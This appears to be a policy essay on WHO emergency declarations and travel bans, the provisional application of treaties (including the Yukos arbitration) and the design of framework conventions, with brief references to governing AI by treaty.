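Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, had circulated in parts of Africa for decades before clusters appeared in Europe in May 2022. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency anyway. By then 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases, but only five deaths.

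The opponents had reasonable arguments. Most infections were among men who have sex with men, severe illness was rare, and some members feared that a declaration would stigmatise patients. Supporters pointed to rising case numbers and the virus's spread to new places. The regulations did not require Tedros to follow the majority, and he said publicly how the members had divided.

His decision settled in practice that the committee only advises. It also left Directors-General with less protection from angry governments, because they can no longer say that the experts gave them no choice.

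### How many governments follow the advice

WHO usually advises against closing borders, and researchers have used this advice to measure compliance. In *Domestic Politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2017), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop compiled data on trade and travel barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic and found that nearly a quarter of states had imposed barriers against WHO's advice. Some banned pork imports, although people do not catch influenza from eating pork. She argues that leaders impose visible barriers for domestic political cover, which they need most when their health system is weak.

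*Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) used government websites, news reports and other public sources to compare each country's travel policy with WHO's recommendations. It found that 58 countries, about 30 per cent, had exceeded or disregarded the advice, mostly by refusing entry to people who had recently been in the affected region of West Africa. Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to residents of the region despite being rich countries with strong health systems, so weak health systems cannot fully explain the restrictions.

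Compliance with WHO's travel advice collapsed in 2020. On 30 January, WHO advised against any travel or trade restriction. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported measures to WHO that significantly interfered with international traffic, a count that omits governments that did not report. By late April, the UN's tourism agency found restrictions at all 217 destinations it tracked. The last figure overstates noncompliance, because by then WHO no longer opposed all travel measures.

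These counts are based on the assumption that WHO's advice was correct, which is doubtful for COVID-19. Using a model of travel and infection, Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the closure of Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days but cut the number of cases exported abroad by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February. They also found that travel limits had little lasting effect unless people reduced transmission within the country. Early restrictions may therefore have given some countries a few useful weeks, which most of them wasted. The case against entry bans is stronger for Ebola, because people with Ebola are usually not infectious until they have symptoms.

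This happened again in 2026. WHO first advised that "no country should close its borders", and its formal recommendations, in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), did not include suspending flights or refusing entry. A US ban on certain non-citizens who had been in DR Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days took effect on 18 May, the day after the declaration, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026). Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports that Jordan and Bahrain announced bans on 19 May and that Canada followed a week later. The American, Canadian and Bahraini bans all covered South Sudan, where WHO had documented no cases by 22 May.

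Other governments followed the advice. The EU's health security committee decided on 22 May that even screening arriving passengers was unnecessary. The European Commission kept that position in June, when the United States urged European countries to impose restrictions before the football World Cup.

Worsnop has also argued, in *Provoking Barriers* (2017), that the 2014 declaration prompted some of the barriers that WHO was advising against. Timing alone cannot prove this, since cases were rising quickly in the same weeks. The 2026 bans came soon after the declaration, which fits her argument, but laboratories had confirmed the virus only two days before the declaration, and governments may have been reacting to that news. If she is right, declarations partly undermine WHO's own advice, and officials have some reason to hesitate over a declaration for the sake of the affected country.

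### Why reporting early can be a bad bargain

Mexico reported the 2009 influenza outbreak promptly, and Rassy and Smith (2013) estimate that the country then lost almost a million overseas visitors over five months, worth about $2.8 billion. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. The bans affected the country that had looked hardest for the variant, although Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa reported it, which showed that it was already in Europe.

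Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, think the same fear probably made China slow to notify WHO about COVID-19. The state that reports an outbreak immediately bears the whole loss of trade and tourism, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. A government or company deciding whether to disclose a serious AI incident would face the same trade-off.

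By 22 May 2026, Uganda had only two confirmed cases, both in people who had come from DR Congo, and no onward transmission. But it was on every list of banned countries. KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe because other governments' rules made them impossible to staff. According to The Observer, Ugandan officials also complained that WHO was publishing their figures together with the far larger Congolese ones, which they believed was damaging tourism. Tedros acknowledged the complaint, and WHO began to separate the figures. He also asked governments to reconsider their travel bans, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Uganda had itself suspended direct flights with DR Congo.

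The regulations give reporting states some protection. WHO generally must not share what they report with other governments until it declares an emergency or confirms international spread. WHO can also use unofficial reports, which gives states less reason to stay silent because the news is likely to come out anyway. But no fund compensates states for losses caused by restrictions that WHO advised against, and the states that impose them face no penalty. Until that changes, governments that meet the 24-hour reporting duty act against their short-term interest and get little in return.

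### The "pandemic emergency" level

The 2024 amendments created a higher alert, the pandemic emergency. It applies to an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely within several states, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and is causing substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk is enough. The disease must also require rapid, equitable international action that involves whole governments and societies.

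Whenever there is an ordinary emergency, the Director-General must also consider whether the conditions for a pandemic emergency are met, and declares one by the same procedure. In May and again in August, the committee advised that the 2026 Ebola epidemic did not meet those conditions, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

The new "pandemic emergency" level gives legal meaning to "pandemic", a word that governments seem to react to. This is a sensible response to March 2020, when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. The level changes little else in the regulations, since WHO's new duties to help countries obtain vaccines and medicines also apply to ordinary emergencies. It would have a larger effect through the Pandemic Agreement, which uses the same definition. Once that treaty is in force, a declaration would trigger obligations for its parties.

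The amendments also put the extra level above the existing emergency declaration, though many critics had asked for one below it. Berman and Sharma describe proposals for a graded alarm that would start with a high-risk outbreak in a single country, before it became a full emergency. Negotiators considered and rejected an "early action alert" of roughly this kind. A Director-General who faces a worrying cluster in one country still has to choose between declaring an emergency, which may lead to travel bans, and raising no formal alarm.

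## Applying a treaty before it is in force

Provisional application lets states carry out a treaty before it enters into force. It can be almost as quick as a WHO emergency declaration, which takes effect at once but obliges governments to do very little. By contrast, provisional application creates binding duties, often while parliaments are still considering the text. Syria used it to take on the duties of the Chemical Weapons Convention a month early. Because of provisional application, Russia now owes its former oil investors about $50 billion plus interest under the Energy Charter Treaty, which it signed but never ratified.

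### How states agree to it, and how they leave

Under the basic rule in Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states apply a treaty or part of it provisionally if the treaty itself provides for this or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. The article has only two paragraphs, and lawyers have complained that it is imprecise. The UN's International Law Commission, which had drafted the original text, returned to the subject in 2012 and completed its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* in 2021. The guide's twelve guidelines are not binding, though most of them restate existing law.

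The Guide describes four ways to agree, and its annex reprints clauses that governments have used:

- A clause in the treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 lets a state declare, when it signs or ratifies, that it will apply two articles on arms exports straight away.
- A separate treaty. In 2002 Caribbean governments signed a short protocol to get a regional climate change centre running before its founding agreement had the seven ratifications it needed.
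- A resolution of an international organisation or conference. Members of the UN's tourism agency used one to apply a change to its statutes that too few of them had approved.
- A declaration by one state, if the others accept it. The commission thinks they must do so expressly, so silence is not enough.

The states also choose the starting date, which can be the day of signature, a fixed date or the day a government sends a notice. Britain and the EU signed their post-Brexit trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began applying it two days later, four months before it entered into force.

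Under the 2021 Guide, provisional application creates a legally binding obligation unless the states agree otherwise, and a state that breaks it is responsible under international law. Lawyers took some time to settle this. The commission's drafts in the 1960s used the phrase "provisional entry into force", which the Dutch government understood as a non-binding arrangement that states could suspend at will. *First report on the provisional application of treaties* (Gómez Robledo, 2013) recounts how delegates at the Vienna conference came to prefer "provisional application". Italy argued that entry into force is a formal legal event, while application is a matter of practice.

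A state can end provisional application more easily than it can withdraw from a treaty in force. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, it can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission considered requiring a notice period but decided against it. Rights and duties that arose during provisional application survive after it ends.

Otherwise, provisional application ends for a state when the treaty enters into force for that state. This may happen years after the treaty enters into force for others, or never. Some commodity agreements never entered into force, and governments extended their provisional application past the agreements' planned expiry dates.

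National law limits provisional application less than a government might hope. A state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. It can claim that its consent was invalid because the minister lacked authority only if the violation of national law was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. It can, however, negotiate limits in advance. Trade agreements between the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) and other countries often allow provisional application only where a state's constitution or laws permit it. The Energy Charter Treaty has a similar clause, and courts dealt with disputes over its wording for well over a decade.

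### Five cases and the time they saved

| Treaty | How states agreed | Applied from | In force | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT (trade) | Separate protocol | 1 January 1948 | Never | 47 years of use |
| International Energy Agency | Clause in the treaty | 18 November 1974 | 19 January 1976 | 14 months |
| Seabed mining agreement | Clause, with a right to decline | 16 November 1994 | 28 July 1996 | 20 months |
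| Protocol 14 (human rights court) | Agreement among the parties | 1 June 2009 at the earliest | 1 June 2010 | Up to 12 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, for Syria | Syria's own declaration | 14 September 2013 | 14 October 2013 | 30 days |

The longest case of provisional application began before Article 25 existed. In October 1947, 23 governments completed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which cut tariffs on roughly a fifth of world trade. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a protocol to apply it from 1 January 1948. They expected to need this arrangement only briefly, until an International Trade Organization was set up. In 1950 the US administration gave up asking Congress to approve that organisation, and GATT stayed provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

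Provisional application let GATT's tariff cuts begin two months after signature, when the alternative was probably no agreement for years. But governments had to follow many of GATT's trade rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. Until 1979 the United States relied on this exception to put duties on subsidised imports without first showing, as GATT required, that the imports harmed American producers. Congress never approved the agreement, and in several trade laws of the 1950s it stated that it was neither approving nor disapproving it. Provisional application also removed much of the reason to ratify, and almost no government ever accepted GATT definitively.

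The International Energy Agency was a response to the oil shock that began in October 1973, when Arab producers cut exports. On 18 November 1974, 13 months after the shock began, sixteen industrial countries signed an agreement to hold emergency oil stocks and share supplies in a crisis. They applied it provisionally from that day, as far as their laws allowed. Otherwise they would have had to wait until January 1976. An earlier decision also helped them move quickly. The council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had created the agency three days before the signing. No new supply crisis tested the oil-sharing duties during the 14 months of provisional application.

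A government can gain more from provisional application than the number of months suggests, as the seabed agreement shows. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was due to enter into force on 16 November 1994, with deep-sea mining rules that most industrial countries had rejected. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote those rules. From the day the convention entered into force, the agreement applied provisionally to every state that had consented to its adoption and had not notified the UN otherwise, so silence counted as consent, much as it does for shipping amendments. Without this clause, the old rules would have operated for 20 months while the countries most able to mine the seabed stayed outside them.

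The drafters also set a deadline, perhaps with GATT in mind. Provisional application would stop when the agreement entered into force, or in November 1998 if too few of the main seabed-mining states had accepted it by then. States that had not ratified could remain provisional members of the seabed authority, but only until November 1998. The United States was a provisional member and lost its membership that month because the Senate had not approved the treaty.

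Some parties to the European Convention on Human Rights applied parts of Protocol 14 early while one country was blocking it. The protocol, opened for signature in May 2004, was meant to help the European Court of Human Rights with a backlog that reached about 100,000 cases. It needed ratification by all 47 parties. The other 46 ratified it, but the lower house of Russia's parliament voted it down in December 2006. In Madrid on 12 May 2009, the parties agreed that any of them could accept two of its procedures early, which let single judges reject hopeless applications and committees of three decide routine cases. Ten states did so, including Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to the commission's Guide.

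Early application saved a year at most, after five years of waiting. The new procedures applied only to cases against states that had volunteered, so they could not be used for the cases against Russia, which made up more than a quarter of the backlog. Russia ratified in February 2010, and the protocol entered into force for everyone that June. The Madrid arrangement may have helped by showing Moscow that the others could go ahead without it, though Russia had other reasons to improve its relations with Europe.

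Syria's case was the fastest. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and declared that it would apply the treaty without waiting the usual 30 days. On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, set a timetable for destroying Syria's weapons. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, and the destruction of equipment began on 6 October, eight days before the convention entered into force for Syria.

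The legal basis was weak. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators had never discussed one. According to the Guide, the OPCW's head called Syria's declaration a "request" and passed it on to the other parties, none of whom objected. The commission cites this as an example of provisional application by declaration, although it also holds that the other parties must expressly accept it. The council's decision of 27 September might count as acceptance. The question may not have mattered much, because the UN Security Council made the timetable binding the same day.

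The thirty days mattered because inspectors got into Syria during them, while the threat of force was still fresh. Even so, Syria's declaration of its stocks was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017.

### Yukos

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company. Between 2003 and 2006, Russia arrested its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, imposed multi-billion-dollar tax demands and auctioned off one of its main production businesses. Yukos went bankrupt in August 2006. Russia said it was punishing tax fraud. Three companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, which had together held most of Yukos's shares, said Russia's aim was to seize the company's assets. They took Russia to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy.

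Russia had signed that treaty on 17 December 1994. The government sent it to parliament in August 1996, where it met fierce opposition, and parliament never approved it. In April 1998 the treaty entered into force for the states that had ratified it. Russia was not among them, so the shareholders could bring their claims only if provisional application bound Russia.

Article 45 of the treaty commits each signatory to apply it provisionally "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with that state's constitution, laws or regulations. Signatories could also opt out by declaration, and twelve did, including Norway, Japan and Australia. Russia made no declaration, but the arbitrators held in their interim award of 30 November 2009 that it could still rely on the limitation clause. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, published the award.

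The parties then disagreed about what had to be consistent with national law. Russia argued that each article of the treaty had to be consistent on its own, so it had never been bound by the article on arbitration, because Russian law did not let private arbitrators judge the state's use of its public powers. The shareholders argued that the only question was whether Russian law accepted provisional application at all, and that if it did, the whole treaty applied.

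The arbitrators sided with the shareholders. They reasoned that "such provisional application" refers back to the provisional application of "this Treaty", meaning all of it. They also thought Russia's reading would let a government make new claims about its own law after a dispute had begun. State practice gave them some support, because the six states that had openly relied on the clause, including Austria and Italy, had used it to exclude the entire treaty rather than single articles. In case they were wrong, the arbitrators also tested the arbitration article alone and found no conflict with Russian law.

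They had one piece of evidence that was awkward for Russia. When the government sent the treaty to parliament, it stated in an explanatory note that the provisions on provisional application conformed to Russian law. Voon and Mitchell's *Ending International Investment Agreements* describes this evidence and the later case in the Dutch courts, which had power over the awards because the arbitration took place in The Hague.

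| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2009 | Arbitrators | They can hear the case |
| 18 July 2014 | Arbitrators | Russia must pay about $50 billion |
| 20 April 2016 | Hague District Court | Awards set aside |
| 18 February 2020 | Hague Court of Appeal | Awards reinstated |
| 5 November 2021 | Dutch Supreme Court | Russia's treaty arguments fail for good; its fraud claim needs a hearing |
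| February 2024 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Fraud claim rejected |
| 17 October 2025 | Dutch Supreme Court | Russia's last appeal rejected |

The District Court preferred Russia's reading, partly because of the word "regulations". It reasoned that no state would use a regulation to ban provisional application altogether, so the clause must concern conflicts with particular articles. This is a good textual argument, but the court went much further. It found an inconsistency wherever Russian law provided no legal basis for such arbitration, even if it did not prohibit it.

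The Court of Appeal rejected that test and held that an inconsistency exists only where a state cannot obey both the treaty and its own law. It also adopted a third reading of the clause, which the shareholders had put forward on appeal. Under this reading, the whole treaty applies provisionally except for any categories of provision that national law bars from such application. The court found no such bar in Russian law. Like the arbitrators, it considered Russia's article-by-article objections and rejected them.

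According to Bitter's *The Arbitration Option in Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty*, the Supreme Court called this third reading correct in principle but did not have to choose between the readings, since Russia lost on either. The court cannot review lower courts' rulings on foreign law, so it left their findings about Russian law in place. The exact meaning of the disputed treaty sentence was still not entirely settled after three courts and a panel of arbitrators had considered it.

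The remaining argument was that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the appeal judges had been wrong to dismiss this argument on procedural grounds (Dutch Supreme Court, 2021, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*). The Amsterdam judges then rejected it because Russia had raised it too late. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in October 2025 (Wilts, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*) and called it "a definitive end" to the legal battle (AP, 2025).

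The sum due, with interest, had by then passed $65 billion (OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025)). The shareholders still have to collect it. In March 2026 the High Court in London ruled that they could seek to enforce the awards against Russian state assets in Britain (The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026)). The judgment left open the possibility that Russia could resist paying the shareholders' legal costs if they had engaged in procedural misconduct (WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026)).

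Russia tried to leave on 20 August 2009, after the hearings but before the arbitrators had ruled on jurisdiction. It gave notice that it would not become a party, which under the treaty ended provisional application 60 days later. But a survival clause binds a departing signatory for another 20 years towards investments made before it left. The clause applied even to states that never ratified, unless they had refused it, and Russia had not. Russia's signature in December 1994 could therefore lead to new claims until October 2029, almost 35 years later.

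Russia's loss depended both on its treatment of Yukos and on provisional application, without which no one outside Russia could have heard the claims. Bitter describes provisional application as the difference between $50 billion and nothing. Voon and Mitchell think the awards reduce the distinction between provisional application and ratification, and that governments may respond by avoiding treaties with provisional application clauses.

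Better drafting would probably solve most of the problem. The Arms Trade Treaty names the two articles that states may apply early and includes only states that volunteer, so nobody has to guess what national law allows. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, opting out by declaration was also clearer than relying on the limitation clause, but it did not release a state completely. Australia opted out of most of the treaty but remained provisionally bound by the part on its institutions until December 2021, according to Verdragenbank's *The Energy Charter Treaty*.

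### Parliaments

The complaint against provisional application is that a minister's signature can bind the country before parliament has voted, or after parliament has declined to. The International Law Commission says in its Guide that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures", but governments can still use it that way. Russia's Duma never approved the Energy Charter Treaty, but the arbitrators found that under Russian law the executive could decide to be bound by signature.

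The EU's trade agreement with Canada is a milder example. Most of it has applied provisionally since September 2017. Cyprus's parliament voted against the agreement in 2020 and the French Senate did so in 2024, but the agreement still applies because neither government formally notified the EU that it could not ratify. The EU defends provisional application on the grounds that the European Parliament approved the agreement first and that the most disputed part, on investor courts, was left out. Still, a parliament finds it harder to reject a treaty that has operated for years and that companies already rely on.

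States have answered the objection in quite different ways, according to their own statements, which the United Nations has collected:

| State | Practice |
|---|---|
| Australia | Generally does not apply treaties provisionally; may exchange a non-binding political promise instead |
| Austria | Applies a treaty provisionally only once parliament has approved it |
| Belarus | Has used provisional application more than 200 times, by order of the president, the government or a ministry |
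| Belgium | Accepts it internationally, but gives it effect in Belgian law only after parliament consents |
| Brazil | Rejects it for itself, with a reservation to Article 25 |
| Canada | Waits until any law needed to carry out the treaty is in force |

Austria began to use provisional application after it joined the EU in 1995, because the EU relies on it heavily. If a treaty does not let states choose their own starting date, Austria declares that it will apply the treaty provisionally only after its parliament has approved. This can still save time, because a state usually has to wait for enough other states to ratify after its own parliament has approved.

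The value of requiring parliamentary approval before a treaty is provisionally applied depends on what is causing the delay. The requirement would not have slowed Protocol 14, which 46 states had already ratified while they waited for Russia. The objection that provisional application bypasses parliaments hardly applies there, since the states that volunteered were applying rules they had already agreed to. But the requirement would have prevented the trade agreement between Britain and the EU from applying in time, because negotiators finished it a week before the old arrangements expired, leaving no time for a normal parliamentary examination on either side.

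Australia's alternative is a political promise to behave as if the treaty applied. This is quick and needs no parliamentary approval, but a state that breaks such a promise breaches no legal duty, and nobody could take that state to arbitration.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is closer to the trade agreement than to Protocol 14. By late 2026 only the EU had ratified it, so if every signatory followed the Austrian practice, the EU would have had nobody to apply the treaty with.

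## Framework conventions and their later protocols

A framework convention is meant for when governments agree that there is a problem but not on what each of them must do about it. It leaves the hard duties to later protocols. Provisional application, by contrast, is useful only once governments have finished a text. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a framework convention, though it has no protocols yet.

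### What the first treaty contains

According to Villalobos and Maas's study of treaty design for AI, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a framework convention normally has three types of clause. Some set the aims of all the agreements that will follow. Others commit the parties in broad terms, for instance to take measures or develop policies. The rest create bodies to continue the work, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat. The broad commitments bind the parties as soon as the convention enters into force, though it can be hard to say what would breach them.

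The UN climate convention of 1992 is the best-known example. It aims to keep greenhouse gases below the level that would dangerously disturb the climate. Developed countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but the wording was loose enough that missing this aim broke no clear duty. The convention also set up a yearly conference and a scientific advisory body, and required parties to report their emissions. Under its article on protocols, the secretariat must circulate a draft protocol at least six months before the conference that considers it, and only parties to the convention may join a protocol.

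None of this makes the protocol quick, since it still goes through every stage from bargaining to ratification. The convention can save only the time spent deciding to negotiate, which was 27 months for the AI convention. That can be worthwhile, but it is much less than the word "framework" tends to suggest.

Some conventions regulate certain issues in detail and leave others to a later protocol. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules for shipments, because governments agreed on those, and left liability for damage to a protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later it still had too few ratifications to enter into force.

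### How long the second step takes

The table gives the months from each convention's adoption to the adoption of a later agreement with stricter duties, and from that agreement's adoption to its entry into force.

| Convention | Later agreement | Months to the later text | Months from text to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (Vienna, 1985) | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 30 | 16 |
| Air pollution in Europe and North America (1979) | First sulphur protocol, 1985 | 68 | 26 |
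| Climate (1992) | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 67 | 86 |
| Climate (1992) | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 283 | 11 |
| Biodiversity (1992) | Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms, 2000 | 92 | 43 |
| Biodiversity (1992) | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, 2010 | 221 | 47 |
| Tobacco control (2003) | Protocol on illicit trade, 2012 | 114 | 70 |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the averages mean little. But in every case except ozone, more than five years passed before governments had even a text. Villalobos and Maas give slightly shorter gaps, eleven years for Kyoto and ten for Cartagena, because they count from the convention's entry into force.

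### Why ozone was quick and climate was slow

The thirty months between the ozone convention and its protocol make the framework approach look slightly faster than it was. Governments had been negotiating since 1982 and had tried to write a protocol on CFCs alongside the Vienna Convention. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on most spray cans, which several of them had already imposed at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories were not close to reaching. Neither side gave way, so in March 1985 governments adopted the convention without any limits, along with a resolution to resume the protocol talks and aim to finish in 1987.

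Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The report alarmed the public, although researchers had not yet shown that CFCs were the cause when delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol. Besides this public alarm, the delegates had a subject, a deadline and several years of earlier argument to build on.

The Kyoto talks themselves were not much slower. In April 1995, at their first conference, the parties to the climate convention decided that its commitments were inadequate and gave themselves until 1997 to agree on stronger ones. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol 32 months later. It set binding emission limits for developed countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The delay came before and after the talks. Almost three years passed between the convention's adoption and the start of work on a protocol, and more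 than seven between the protocol's adoption and its entry into force on 16 February 2005.

Kyoto took seven years to enter into force because its ratification threshold was hard to meet without the United States. It needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Russia accounted for about 17 per cent, so the remaining countries could reach only about 47 per cent without it. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after the EU had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

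The Montreal Protocol had a similar requirement. It needed eleven ratifications from states that together used at least two-thirds of the controlled chemicals, so it could not take effect without most of the big users. The threshold therefore doesn't explain the difference, which arose because the largest user wanted the ozone treaty but not the climate one.

Some of the reasons were economic, since replacing a family of chemicals made by a few companies is far easier than changing how a country produces its energy. Others lay in the design of the treaties. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that limited developed countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. Kyoto included no such commitments. The Montreal Protocol did set limits for developing countries, delayed by ten years, and its trade bans pressured states to join.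 States that stayed out of Kyoto faced no comparable trade restrictions.

The delay had a price. Between 1992 and 2005, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly 30 per cent.

The Paris Agreement looks like a reversal of this record. Delegates adopted it on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before a US presidential election that some governments wanted it to precede. It needed 55 parties with 55 per cent of global emissions, a broader test than Kyoto's. It also differed from Kyoto in what it required. Each government sets its own target and must submit it and report on progress, but missing the target doesn't breach the treaty. Because the targets were not binding, President Obama could accept the agreement without asking the Senate.

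The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly largely because it left out the binding emission targets that had slowed the Kyoto Protocol. It was adopted 23 years after the climate convention, and the parties did not finish its rules on trading emission cuts until November 2024. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

### Whether weak beginnings deepen

Supporters of framework conventions expect the first treaty to lead governments, over some years, to accept obligations that they would have refused at the start. They do not usually claim that it solves the problem. States join because the duties are mild. They then meet every year, look at the same scientific reports and get used to having their policies examined. Ministries gain staff dedicated to the treaty, and campaigners gain a promise to hold their government to.

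George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom called this the transformational model and tested it in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). They measured success by depth, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Compliance alone is a poor measure, because states can easily comply with a treaty that requires nothing new. For a set of multilateral environmental agreements, they compared how closely each agreement's design followed the model with how deep its cooperation had become. The agreements closest to the model had not deepened more than the others. They concluded that the record gave little support to the advice to start broad and shallow.

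In 1998 Downs, Barsoom and David Rocke had already given a theoretical reason to expect this. They argued that states that want strong rules do better to begin as a small group and admit others later. Reluctant states can keep the rules weak if they help set them, but have to accept the existing rules if they join later. Downs also thought that scholars were too ready to dismiss enforcement. His *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes how the growth of international cooperation had led many of them to question the value of enforcement.

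The test is inconclusive. Governments tend to choose a soft start for the problems they disagree on most, so agreements of that type might have stayed shallow under any design. Depth is also partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. Finally, the test predates Kyoto's entry into force and the Paris Agreement.

In 2004, Michael Gilligan qualified the theory further by arguing that broad membership weakens an agreement mainly when every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, reluctant states can join without weakening the others' commitments. The Montreal Protocol, which set later deadlines for developing countries, fits this argument quite well.

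The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The 1979 air pollution convention committed governments only to trying to reduce pollution. Its 1985 protocol required a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions, and later protocols set separate limits for each country and covered more pollutants. The commitments appear to have deepened, although several of the states that accepted the 30 per cent cut were already on course to make it, and Britain and the United States did not join the 1985 protocol.

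The climate treaties do not follow the model. They began with vague duties for all parties, then set binding limits for a few, and later moved to self-chosen targets for nearly all. In 2012 the parties agreed to extend Kyoto's limits to cover 2013 to 2020, but the extension needed explicit acceptance by three-quarters of them. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

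### Early entry against a postponed dispute

The best argument for the design may be that it keeps reluctant governments in the negotiations. The US Senate approved the climate convention in October 1992, five months after its adoption. The United States remained a party after rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, so it helped negotiate the Paris Agreement as a member of the same conference. The convention's reporting duty also mattered, because a percentage cut has no clear meaning until governments count their emissions in the same way.

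Villalobos and Maas see framework conventions as one answer to the pacing problem, because governments can agree on a convention first and add detailed rules when they have better evidence. The convention's broad duties are a minimum, so governments can go further at home.

They acknowledge that less ambitious governments may treat the minimum as all they have to do, and that states may ratify some protocols and not others, which would split the group the convention was meant to hold together. They also cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that the need for a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiating any protocol with specific duties will probably be slow and difficult.

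Matz-Lück's point seems right for climate, where governments were still divided in 2001 over who must cut emissions and by how much, the question they had left open in 1992. It fits ozone less well, because new evidence and the prospect of substitutes changed that dispute within two years. Postponing a dispute helps if something is likely to change in the meantime. Villalobos and Maas propose an AI convention with specific duties wherever states already agree, and a list of protocols that states must negotiate by set dates.

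### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics and adopted it on 20 May 2025. It has the usual parts of a framework convention, including a conference of the parties and a procedure for protocols. The hardest question was what vaccine makers should give countries in return for samples or genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. The treaty leaves most of that to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which was still unwritten when members adopted the treaty.

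Under the agreement adopted by WHO (2025), each participating manufacturer must aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer must donate at least half of that, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices. The 20 per cent target applies to no manufacturer until the annex defines who counts as participating, which pathogens are covered and what the contracts contain.

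States can normally join a framework convention while talks on its protocols continue. Under Article 31, however, this agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. This protects governments that care most about vaccines from joining a treaty and never receiving its benefits, but it gives up the main advantage of the two-step design. Until then, no state can become a party, so the conference cannot meet, and the agreement's supply network and financing arrangements cannot start under its authority.

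The Assembly asked a working group to deliver the annex by May 2026. The group missed that date, and on 22 May the Assembly gave it another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The extension allowed for a special session as early as the end of 2026 if governments agreed sooner, but negotiators thought this unlikely.

In July the group was considering two rival models. Under the African governments' "federated" model, countries or regions would keep control of their samples and data, and companies would have to accept binding terms before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would build on existing laboratories and databases, with different routes of access for different users. Both models include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, a permanent identifier for each sample, and binding contracts.

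The contracts are the harder part. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that applying such terms from the earliest research could slow science, burden small companies and lead users to avoid the system. The objection has some force because companies can often get a genetic sequence elsewhere. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan's delegate answered in November that being able to find a sequence elsewhere is not the same as timely and lawful access under agreed rules.

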